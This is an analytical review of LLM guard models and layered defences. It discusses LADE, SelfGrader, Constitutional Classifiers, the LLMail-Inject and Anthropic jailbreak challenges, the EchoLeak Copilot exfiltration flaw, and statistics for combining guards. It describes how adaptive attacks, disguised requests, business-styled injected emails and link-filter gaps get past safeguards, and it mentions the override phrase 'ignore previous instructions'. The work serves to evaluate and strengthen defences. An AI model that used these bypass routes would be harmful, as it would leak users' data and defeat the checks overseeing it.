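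The effect of adversarial training varied by type of work. In banking tasks, it greatly reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of completed tasks, while in tasks on the software platform GitHub, it reduced attacks only a little and many fewer tasks were completed. A company would have to choose the setting using its own tasks, because a setting that suits Maria's mailbox may make a programming assistant useless.

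### Guards that use the protected model's own signals

A language model with safety training often assigns different probabilities to the possible first tokens of its answer when a request is harmful. LADE is a guard that uses this difference. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of every possible first token and selected the 500 whose averages differed most between harmful and harmless requests. These include many tokens besides obvious openings such as "Sorry".

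For each new request, LADE records the probabilities of these tokens as a list of numbers. It then measures the average distance d from this list to the five nearest lists in a reference set of harmful requests. It flags the request if d ≤ τ, a threshold the developers set so that about 90% of the reference set falls within it. The check needs no separate guard model and took 34 milliseconds per request on one graphics card, compared with 86 for Llama Guard 4.

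In a comparison on harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, LADE averaged 96.9% accuracy, WildGuard-7B 94.7%, Llama Guard 4 85.2% and Prompt Guard 2 57.5%, though many of the harmful requests were plain ones that Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to flag. The PAIR method produced the hardest jailbreaks, and LADE caught 78.0% of them. Llama Guard 4 caught only 29.7%, though it caught 93.1% of plain requests from AdvBench.

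The researchers optimised most of these jailbreaks against the protected models, not against LADE. LADE flags only requests that resemble known harmful ones. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because harmless requests are too varied to form a compact group. The rule is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it lets an attacker get past LADE with a harmful request that doesn't resemble the known examples.

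LADE also depends on the safety training of the protected model. On a version of Gemma without that training, it detected none of the harmful AdvBench requests. On the safety-trained Gemma-7B-it, it stopped all 27 successful attacks from one method, but reduced the number of harmful answers obtained by another only from 42 to 41 out of 50. One possible reason is that disguising a request so that the model doesn't recognise it as harmful also removes the signal LADE needs.

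SelfGrader takes the opposite approach and asks the model for its opinion directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, prompt it to grade a request's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and separately to grade its harmlessness on the same scale. They compute each grade as an average of the numbers weighted by the model's probabilities for them. With h for harmfulness and b for harmlessness, the final score is

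D = ½h + ½(100 − b),

and the software blocks the request if D is above 50. A request with h = 70 and b = 20 scores 75. In the tests, the second grade prevented many false alarms. Without it, SelfGrader blocked 29.3% of harmless prompts instead of 1.9%.

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that searched for additions to a prompt that would make the guard allow it. They report that none of the resulting prompts got past SelfGrader, while 47.1% got past Llama Guard. Only 5.7% produced a harmful answer behind Llama Guard, because the protected model, Llama 3 8B, refused most of them by itself. The share that passes the guard is therefore the more useful figure here.

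The adaptive attack's success rate of zero may not hold up. In the same paper, 11.8% of prompts in a fixed multilingual set and 5.3% in a prompt-injection test got past SelfGrader. The sets contain different requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but an adaptive attack that does worse than existing prompts probably wasn't the strongest one available.

SelfGrader also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't settle the matter. With enough good examples in the grading prompt, the theorem bounds the difference between the model's grade and the correct one by

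Γ = label noise + scale mismatch + 100(ε + ε_LM),

where ε covers errors in learning the grading standard from examples and ε_LM covers the model's failure to apply it. An attacker tries to make ε_LM large for one particular request. The theorem doesn't limit how large it can become, and it applies only to the range of requests assumed in the evaluation.

An outside test would add an attacker who is trying to defeat SelfGrader. That attacker could target the combined score D directly, rewrite whole requests instead of adding to them, and use people as well as programs to devise attacks. They could also try text that imitates the grading task, since SelfGrader places the request inside a prompt much as the guards in Kanwat's experiments do. The tester would need to report false alarms at the same threshold used to measure the attacks. QGuard, another guard in the comparison, also let no attacks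 through, but only because it blocked nearly every harmless prompt too.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has made the strongest case for relying on learned guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects the company's Claude models against jailbreaks, especially "universal" ones that work for many harmful requests. The system focuses on a narrow range of extreme dangers, such as chemical weapons.

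The developers begin with a "constitution", a written list of content the classifiers should block and related content they should allow. It might rule out help with making a nerve agent but permit ordinary questions about household chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers. The developers then expand this data by rephrasing it, translating it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new danger emerges, they can change the constitution and generate new training data.

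One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer. The output classifier updates its estimate with each new token, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant change. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are good results for a guard that a company could use in practice, but the prompts were prepared in advance. Anthropic's public challenge, in which people attacked the system directly, was a harder test.

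The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), introduces an "exchange classifier" that judges an answer together with the conversation. The earlier output classifier judged the answer alone, and some answers seem harmless unless they are read with the question.

To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. For example, if the first check uses 1 unit of computing power, the second uses 50, and 5% of exchanges need both, the average is 3.5 units per exchange instead of 50. The developers also use linear probes, simple classifiers that work on the protected model's internal activations. These add little computation because the model already computes the activations.

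Together, these changes cut the system's compute use to about one-fortieth of what running the exchange classifier on everything would require, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Anthropic also reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks over more than 1,700 hours of human testing. Both papers come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, later reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, although it triggered many flags in the process.

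Anthropic has advantages that most users of guards lack. It keeps the weights private, so attackers can't practise on their own copy, and it can suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. The classifiers also cover a narrow subject, and few customers have a good reason to ask for detailed help with chemical weapons. Maria's assistant is harder to guard, because the same request to send a document can be dangerous or routine depending on the email.

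### How much harder attacks become

Nasr and colleagues counted the attempts their search needed, though they didn't set out to measure the effort attacks take. Against the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with no guard, the median successful search took 13 attempts. It took 21 with Prompt Guard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI Detector and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort somewhat, particularly for PIGuard. With GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 attempts without a guard, and even PIGuard raised it only to 82.

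Hardening a guard helps more when attackers can't practise in private. An attacker with a private copy of the system needs a little more computing time to make 46 attempts instead of 13. If every attempt has to be a real email to Maria, her employer has dozens of chances to notice a stranger whose messages keep triggering the guard.

Meta's point that guards stop less motivated attackers also holds. The context-aware detector reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 59.6% to zero, which is a real benefit if most attacks on a product are of that kind. But no trial has shown a guard that withstands a well-informed attacker with many attempts while still letting a general-purpose agent do its work.

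## What public challenges and incidents have shown

Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject contest from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants attacked an email assistant much like Maria's. They knew every defence in advance, whereas Nasr and colleagues didn't tell their contestants which defence they were facing.

### Microsoft's email challenge

Each participant played a stranger who could email the assistant's user, and tried to make the assistant take a specific action that the user hadn't requested. On some levels the attacker also had to extract data from the inbox. For an attack to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, the defence had to clear it, and the protected model had to comply, so each success was against the whole system.

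According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the organisers used four defences separately and then all together. Three were guards. Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft also offers to customers, scores the text itself. TaskTracker is a classifier that works on the protected model's internal activations. The third guard was a language model acting as a judge. The other defence, Spotlighting, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the protected model can tell it apart from the user's request.

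*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which each combination of scenario, protected model and defence was a separate level, so participants could tailor an attack to each defence. The paper notes that researchers have proposed many defences against injection but have done little systematic testing against adaptive attackers.

In the first phase, 224 teams made 370,724 submissions, or about 1,650 each across all levels. A team needed only one successful email to solve a level, so the number of levels solved is a poor measure of how often a single email gets through.

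Teams also chose which levels to attack. Microsoft offered $10,000 in prizes, with bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others had solved. The bonuses probably drew the strongest teams to the hardest defences, which would raise the share of teams that beat them. But beginners may never have tried those defences, which would lower that share, so a count of successful teams is hard to interpret.

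The participants weren't typical attackers either. Two of the top four teams came from the security company Trend Micro, and one of these said its experience building injection detectors had helped early on. Security professionals like these are better prepared than most spammers, but a criminal group with a reliable attack on a real product would have little reason to reveal it for a share of $10,000.

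The winner, who competed alone, solved 36 levels without being able to read the assistant's replies. They remarked that a real attacker would test on their own account first. The contest was harder in this way than attacking a product that anyone can buy, but easier because the protected models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, were small by current standards. A model that resists injections better would have lowered every success rate, even with the same guards.

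A second phase began in March 2025 with two of the old scenarios and stronger defences. The organisers added a blocklist designed to catch earlier successful submissions and paraphrases of them, cleaned the input, upgraded both classifiers and rewrote the judge's prompt. They also changed the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the protected model from following instructions in emails. Because all these changes were made together, any difference between the phases can't be attributed to the guards alone.

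Microsoft (2025) reports more than 800 participants in a later post about its defences. It has released over 370,000 of their prompts as a public dataset, which gives other developers attacks written by people who knew the defences. The dataset will be less useful for testing any guard trained on it.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its Constitutional Classifiers, the guards trained on data generated from written rules. Participants had seven days to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards, and counted it as a success if the two shared enough detail.

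According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a nearly universal one, but had to supply parts of one answer and change the jailbreak considerably for some other questions. The remaining two used jailbreaks that Anthropic didn't consider universal.

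Four out of 339 is 1.2%, but Anthropic seems to have left out people who tried and never passed a level, because its chart shows that all 339 participants passed the first one. Every participant counted therefore got at least one answer that satisfied the grader, although the first question may have been much easier than the others.

Anthropic's emphasis on universal jailbreaks makes sense when a criminal needs help with many steps. Someone who lacks only one piece of information can use a narrower jailbreak. By that standard, the two participants whose methods weren't universal and those who passed several but not all of the eight levels also defeated the guards.

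Anthropic had earlier run a private bounty programme on a prototype of the classifiers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Largest advertised prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

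The counts are too small to show whether the guards became weaker between the two tests. If people find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%. The tests also differed in the number of questions and the feedback, so their results wouldn't be directly comparable even if chance played no part. Some weakening is still plausible, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests, which Anthropic later corrected, and a stricter guard should be harder to beat.

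Anthropic says the public challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has longer than a week, and the successful attacks came at the end of the challenge.

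Two days after the challenge started, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, the bounty-programme company that organised the challenge with Anthropic, describes them as four teams. The late successes may have come from the extra time, from the money, or from participants who joined because of the money.

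The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic rechecked the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth, so grading errors probably didn't change the number of winners.

The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of this system's successor, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026). In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. The use of outside testers makes this result more credible than a purely internal one. But the testing took less than half the time that participants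 spent on the 2025 challenge, and an attack again had to succeed on all eight questions to count.

### EchoLeak

Contest organisers decide what counts as a success and can count the attempts, which isn't the case when researchers find weaknesses in products. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak a user's private data by sending one email. The flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

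The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. It was enough that they later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse the case from Aim's published report and describe three safeguards that failed:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Flag instructions hidden in outside content | It cleared an email written like ordinary business correspondence |
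| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | It didn't cover every form a link can take |
| Approved list of domains | Stop the user's software from loading content from unknown sites | An approved Microsoft service could pass data to other sites |

Only the classifier was a guard model. The other two safeguards were rules in ordinary code, and both had gaps. A correct verdict on the email would have stopped the attack before it reached those rules. Even after the classifier's mistake, nothing would have leaked if either rule had covered the case.

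Aim found EchoLeak by studying a commercial product from the outside. In the laboratory tests, Kanwat's attacker with access to scores and the automated search by Nasr and colleagues both had far more information about a guard than an outsider normally gets. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that he and his colleagues spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Keeping a guard's weights private evidently didn't protect this product from a small group of experts who could spend months on it.

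The case can't be used to calculate a bypass rate for Microsoft's classifier, because outsiders don't know how many other emails it flagged or how many versions Aim tried before one worked. Reddy and Gujral note that a crude order to ignore previous instructions would have triggered the classifier. Prompt Guard 2's results on InjecAgent fit the same pattern.

According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found related problems in May. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for such a repair. Microsoft then corrected the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes more kinds of links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let organisations keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These changes don't depend on a classifier recognising a carefully worded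 malicious email.

Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft's advisory said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded "Exploitation: none" on 14 June 2025, in an entry copied by the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). CISA's entry may not be independent evidence, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft is best placed to search the logs. Victims probably would not have noticed an attack, because it could make Copilot leave the attacker's email out of its answer.

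Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration on a real product, Copilot, by researchers who reported it privately. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores rate how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how often Copilot's safeguards fail.

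### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which then identified several software vulnerabilities (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*). A report of the bypass led the US government to place export controls on 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same underlying model. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals immediately but had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

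Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it described a potential narrow jailbreak and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. If that is correct, the bypass defeated the safeguards but gave an attacker little that they couldn't already get. A bypass rate wouldn't show this, because it counts all answers equally, whether or not they are freely available elsewhere.

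The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier to block the technique Amazon had flagged, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). Anthropic used a guard as the fix, but the case is weaker evidence that a guard had failed, because "safeguards" can refer to a model's own safety training as well as to the classifiers around it. If the new classifier blocks only the reported technique, attackers can get round it with new wording, as they could with Kanwat's pattern filter.

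### Counting failures without knowing the attempts

Published incidents give a poor picture of how often guards fail in use, partly because of how companies define a vulnerability. In its post about defences, Microsoft says it counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has an effect on security, such as leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. If a classifier misses an injection in an email but a link filter then stops the leak, the classifier's error may never appear in a public catalogue.

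The guard's successes are even less visible. A company has little reason to announce each attack its classifier flagged, and a researcher whose attack failed usually has nothing to publish. EchoLeak became public because every safeguard in its path failed. A collection of such cases will make guards look useless, but it shows little about how often they stop attacks.

Incident counts can mislead readers about which of two products is better defended. Suppose attackers make 100,000 injection attempts a year against one assistant and succeed twice, while they make 50 attempts against another and succeed once. The first assistant has twice as many incidents, but its attack success rate is 0.002%, compared with 2% for the second. A product with no published incidents may be well defended, or researchers may not have examined it closely.

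Maria's employer could collect some of the missing numbers itself. Each time the list of approved recipients blocks a message, someone can check whether an injected email caused the attempt and whether the guard had cleared that email. If both are true, the guard missed an attack, but the attempt did no harm. The total is a minimum, because the list doesn't catch attacks that never tried to send anything to an unapproved address.

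## How to combine several verdicts

The value of a guard's verdict as evidence about a text depends on how often the guard errs and how common attacks are. A second guard's verdict adds evidence only to the extent that the two guards make different mistakes.

### How much one verdict is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If 1 email in 1,000 is an attack, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999 before any guard has checked the email. After a verdict,

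odds after = odds before × P(verdict | attack) / P(verdict | harmless).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a flag, it is the guard's recall divided by its false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate on Meta's private benchmark, so a flag multiplies the odds by 97.5. For a clearance, the ratio is the share of attacks the guard misses divided by the share of harmless texts it clears. Here that is 0.025 / 0.99, so a clearance divides the odds by about 40.

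The table applies these rates to a million emails, of which 1,000 are attacks. The last row assumes that an adaptive attacker has cut recall to 5%.

| Emails | Attacks | Harmless | Chance that one of them is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flagged | 975 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| Cleared | 25 | 989,010 | about 1 in 39,600 |
| Cleared, with recall at 5% | 950 | 989,010 | about 1 in 1,040 |

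Even with a guard this accurate, ten out of eleven flags are false alarms. If 1 email in 100 were an attack, about half the flags would be correct.

A clearance is strong evidence against ordinary attacks, but in the last row it is almost no evidence, because it moves the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,040. A recall of 5% is plausible, because Kanwat's retrained guard stopped only 3 of 50 harmful items when the attacker could use its scores.

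Real traffic will contain both kinds of attack. Suppose half the 1,000 attacks are ordinary and half are adaptive. The guard then clears about 12 of the ordinary ones and 475 of the adaptive ones, so 97% of the attacks that reach Maria's assistant come from people who studied the guard.

### Rules for two guards

With two guards, the software can flag an email if either guard flags it, flag it only if both do, or combine the scores into one number. The table compares the first two rules for guards that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless emails. "80% shared" means that when one guard makes an error, the other makes the same error 80% of the time.

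| Rule | Errors | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | | 10% | 1% |
| Flag if either flags | Independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Flag if either flags | 80% shared | 8% | 1.2% |
| Flag only if both flag | Independent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Flag only if both flag | 80% shared | 12% | 0.8% |

When the guards' errors are independent, adding the second guard under the "either" rule cuts missed attacks to a tenth but nearly doubles false alarms. Neither rule changes the results much when the guards share most of their errors, and the developer then pays to run a second model whose verdicts mostly match the first one's.

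Bayes' rule gives the same result. If 1 email in 1,000 is an attack, an email flagged by one of these guards has an 8% chance of being an attack. A flag from a second guard raises this to 89% if their errors are independent, but only to 10% if the guards share 80% of their errors.

An attacker who has beaten one guard must still get past the other under the "either" rule, but not under the "both" rule, so a pair using the "both" rule is at best as strong as its weaker guard. The "both" rule makes sense mainly where false alarms do a lot of harm and few people have a reason to attack.

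A weighted score has the form S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, and the software flags the email if S reaches a threshold. This can catch an email that both guards score moderately high but neither would flag alone. It can also miss an attack that one guard detects, if the attack lowers the other guard's score enough. Under Kanwat's imitation attack, Shieldstral's median score was 0.016. If a second guard gave such a request 0.90, the average would be 0.46, below a threshold of 0.5, whereas the "either" rule would flag the request. A developer who wants a weighted score can keep this protection by also flagging anything that one guard scores very high.

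### Why guards miss the same attacks

Guards from different makers often share training data or a base model. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 on mDeBERTa, an openly licensed Microsoft model, and trained it partly on open-source datasets of injections and jailbreaks. Other developers can use the same model and datasets. The tokenizer usually comes with the base model, so a disguise such as odd spacing can affect every guard built on that base. DARWIN-Guard started from Qwen3Guard and may have inherited some of its blind spots.

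Guards with nothing in common can also fail together, because some attacks are hard for any guard. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard. Each of two guards misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest, and for any given attack, one guard's error makes the other's no more likely. Each guard misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8%,

nearly seven times the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would predict.

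*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service failed to flag prompts optimised against other systems. An attacker may therefore not need to study every guard in a product.

### Counting joint misses

To measure shared errors, a developer runs both guards on the same attacks and counts how many each one misses and how many both miss. If the guards miss shares p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is

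p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero for independent errors. For two guards that each miss 10% and share 80% of their misses, it is 0.78.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) made this count for checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The test had 560 actions that should be blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four general-purpose language models acting as judges.

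| Pair | First misses | Second misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Patterns and a Claude model | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One Claude model missed about half of the actions that the other missed. The patterns missed about the same share of the actions that the Claude model missed as of actions in general, so the patterns' errors were close to independent of the model's.

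Yang also converts such counts into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(share missed by both) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. The two Claude models were worth 1.3 layers, and the patterns with a Claude model 2.1. A pair that misses 10% each and shares 80% of its misses is worth 1.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that combined a DeepSeek model with another judge were worth at most 1.4 layers.

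This is good evidence that adding a second, similar model helps less than multiplying the miss rates suggests. The evidence for the patterns is weaker, because it depends on seven joint misses and Yang's statistical tests did not establish independence. The patterns also missed 53% of the actions in a set covering subjects they weren't written for. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, and someone who knew the patterns could word an action so that none matched. The judges weren't trained as guards, so the exact rates may not carry over to a pair such as Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral.

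A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. With extra patterns for cloud services, the pattern set failed to stop 11.1% of actions instead of 13.9%, but the extra patterns stopped nothing that had been getting past any group of three judges. A developer choosing a second guard should therefore test it on the attacks that the first guard misses, even if another candidate has a better overall score.

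The tester also has to decide how to count a verdict that passes the case to a person. One judge, GPT-5.5, answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% of all 560 if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews those cases.

### When the attacker faces all the guards at once

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards separately and then all together, to test how well a combination withstands an attacker who adapts to it. The protected model was Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes of the protected model's activations and a filter for improbable text.

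An automated search that was aware of each safeguard succeeded on 74% of harmful requests when none was in place. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, while each of the other six safeguards alone left it between 65% and 75%. All seven together let through 2%. The difference from 3% could easily be chance, so the other six added almost nothing measurable against this attacker. A different attack program got 19% past the guard model with a thirtieth of the search budget, so the guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attacker.

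Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether results for single safeguards can predict the result for a stack. For the six safeguards without the guard model, they counted the requests on which the separate attacks against each safeguard had all succeeded, and so predicted that 47% would get through. The assembled stack let through 57%. They conclude that such predictions overstate how well a stack protects.

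Chance in the attacker's search may explain much of this gap. When they ran the same attack twice with no defence, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%. They had predicted that three pairs of weak safeguards would let through a similar share, 65% to 67%, but the pairs actually let through 72% to 76%. A developer who overlaps the results of separate attacks can therefore overestimate how much a pair of safeguards protects, because some attacks fail by chance.

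The remedy is to attack the assembled system, as contestants did on the levels of Microsoft's email challenge that combined all the defences. Attackers can also break the defences in sequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, whose STACK method defeated a pipeline of safeguards this way.

Extra layers also added false refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, 60 of the prompts were refused under at least one safeguard. With all seven running together, 83 were refused. Two of the safeguards change how the protected model generates its answer, and combining them with the others caused refusals that no safeguard had caused alone. Guards that only return verdicts on the same text can't interact in this way, so a developer can find their combined false positive rate by measuring the share of harmless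 texts that at least one of them flags.

### LlamaFirewall as a measured combination

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested two components of LlamaFirewall, Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, on AgentDojo, both separately and combined under the "either" rule. They left out CodeShield, which checks generated code.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
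| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped 57% of the attacks that would have succeeded, AlignmentCheck stopped 84%, and the two together stopped 90%. Meta's model card gives 81.2% for Prompt Guard 2, but at a setting that reduced utility about twice as much.

If Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck had missed attacks independently, the combined attack success rate would have been about 1.2%. The measured rate is a little higher because Prompt Guard 2 caught only 39% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed, compared with 57% overall. By Yang's formula, the pair is worth about 1.7 layers, more than two Claude judges are worth. One likely reason is that Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text, while AlignmentCheck judges what the agent does.

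Prompt Guard 2 wrongly stopped about 1.5% of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed, AlignmentCheck 9.7% and the combination 10.6%, which is nearly the sum of the two. Most of the false alarms therefore come from AlignmentCheck, and a developer who already uses it loses few additional tasks by adding Prompt Guard 2. Adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 is a harder choice, because AlignmentCheck brings much more protection but stops about a tenth of legitimate work and needs a large language model to check each action. In one published example, AlignmentCheck took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds to judge two steps, while Prompt Guard 2 needs under a tenth of a second for a full window of text.

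None of the attacks was adapted to LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa and colleagues applied the scanners to recorded runs in which every attack used the same style of injection. They warn that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks. The 1.75% therefore applies to one well-known attack and doesn't measure how well LlamaFirewall would do against someone trying to beat both components.

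That attacker would have to word the email so that Prompt Guard 2 doesn't flag it, and also make the resulting action seem to serve Maria's request. Under AlignmentCheck's instructions, the judge should assume an action is aligned when in doubt. If the attacker pretends to be a supplier who needs last month's contracts, sending them could pass as part of answering suppliers. Doing both is harder than only avoiding the usual phrases of an injection, but Chennabasappa and colleagues didn't measure how much harder.

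### Why raw scores can't be averaged

LlamaFirewall's "either" rule needs only labels, but a weighted score also requires the guards' numbers to mean the same thing, and they usually don't. Suppose 90% of the texts that one guard scores at 0.9 are attacks, but only half of the texts that another guard scores at 0.9 are. Averaging the two scores would treat them as equally strong evidence.

A guard is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

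ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a guard is 95% confident about a group of verdicts but right about only 75% of them, that group's error is 20 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on public datasets of prompts and answers. They measured calibration error, the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). Several guards gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. The error also varied with the data. Llama Guard 3's was 7.6% on one set of prompts and 33.4% on another, so a correction that works for one kind of traffic may fail on another.

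Jailbreaks made calibration worse for prompts. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a guard's scores can be used as probabilities. These guards date from 2024 or earlier, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3Guard, which ranks harmful texts well but makes many more confident mistakes than the paper's own guard.

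Guards that reason before answering can also be hard to average with other guards, because their scores may be extreme. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. If a developer averages these with scores from a guard that stays between 0.2 and 0.7, the reasoning guard decides nearly every case, whichever guard is more accurate. The developer also has little room to tune the reasoning guard's threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

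Liu, Huang and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, and a T above 1 makes the guard less confident. It leaves the order of a guard's scores unchanged, so it can't help the guard separate attacks from harmless texts. Contextual calibration feeds the guard an empty input and corrects for any bias toward one verdict. Llama Guard 3, for example, gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" only 53.1%. Contextual calibration slightly reduced the error on prompts for most of the guards, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. No method worked for every guard and dataset.

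Poor calibration also affects how many cases reach human reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest on. The researchers set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases. Without special calibration training, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new benchmarks. At that rate, a company planning to review a fifth of its cases would have to review around three fifths.

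Even a perfectly calibrated score needs adjusting for how common attacks are. If half the texts in a test set are attacks, the starting odds are even, so a calibrated score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, means the evidence in the text multiplies the odds of an attack by 9. In Maria's mail, where the starting odds are 1 to 999, the same score means about a 0.9% chance of an attack.

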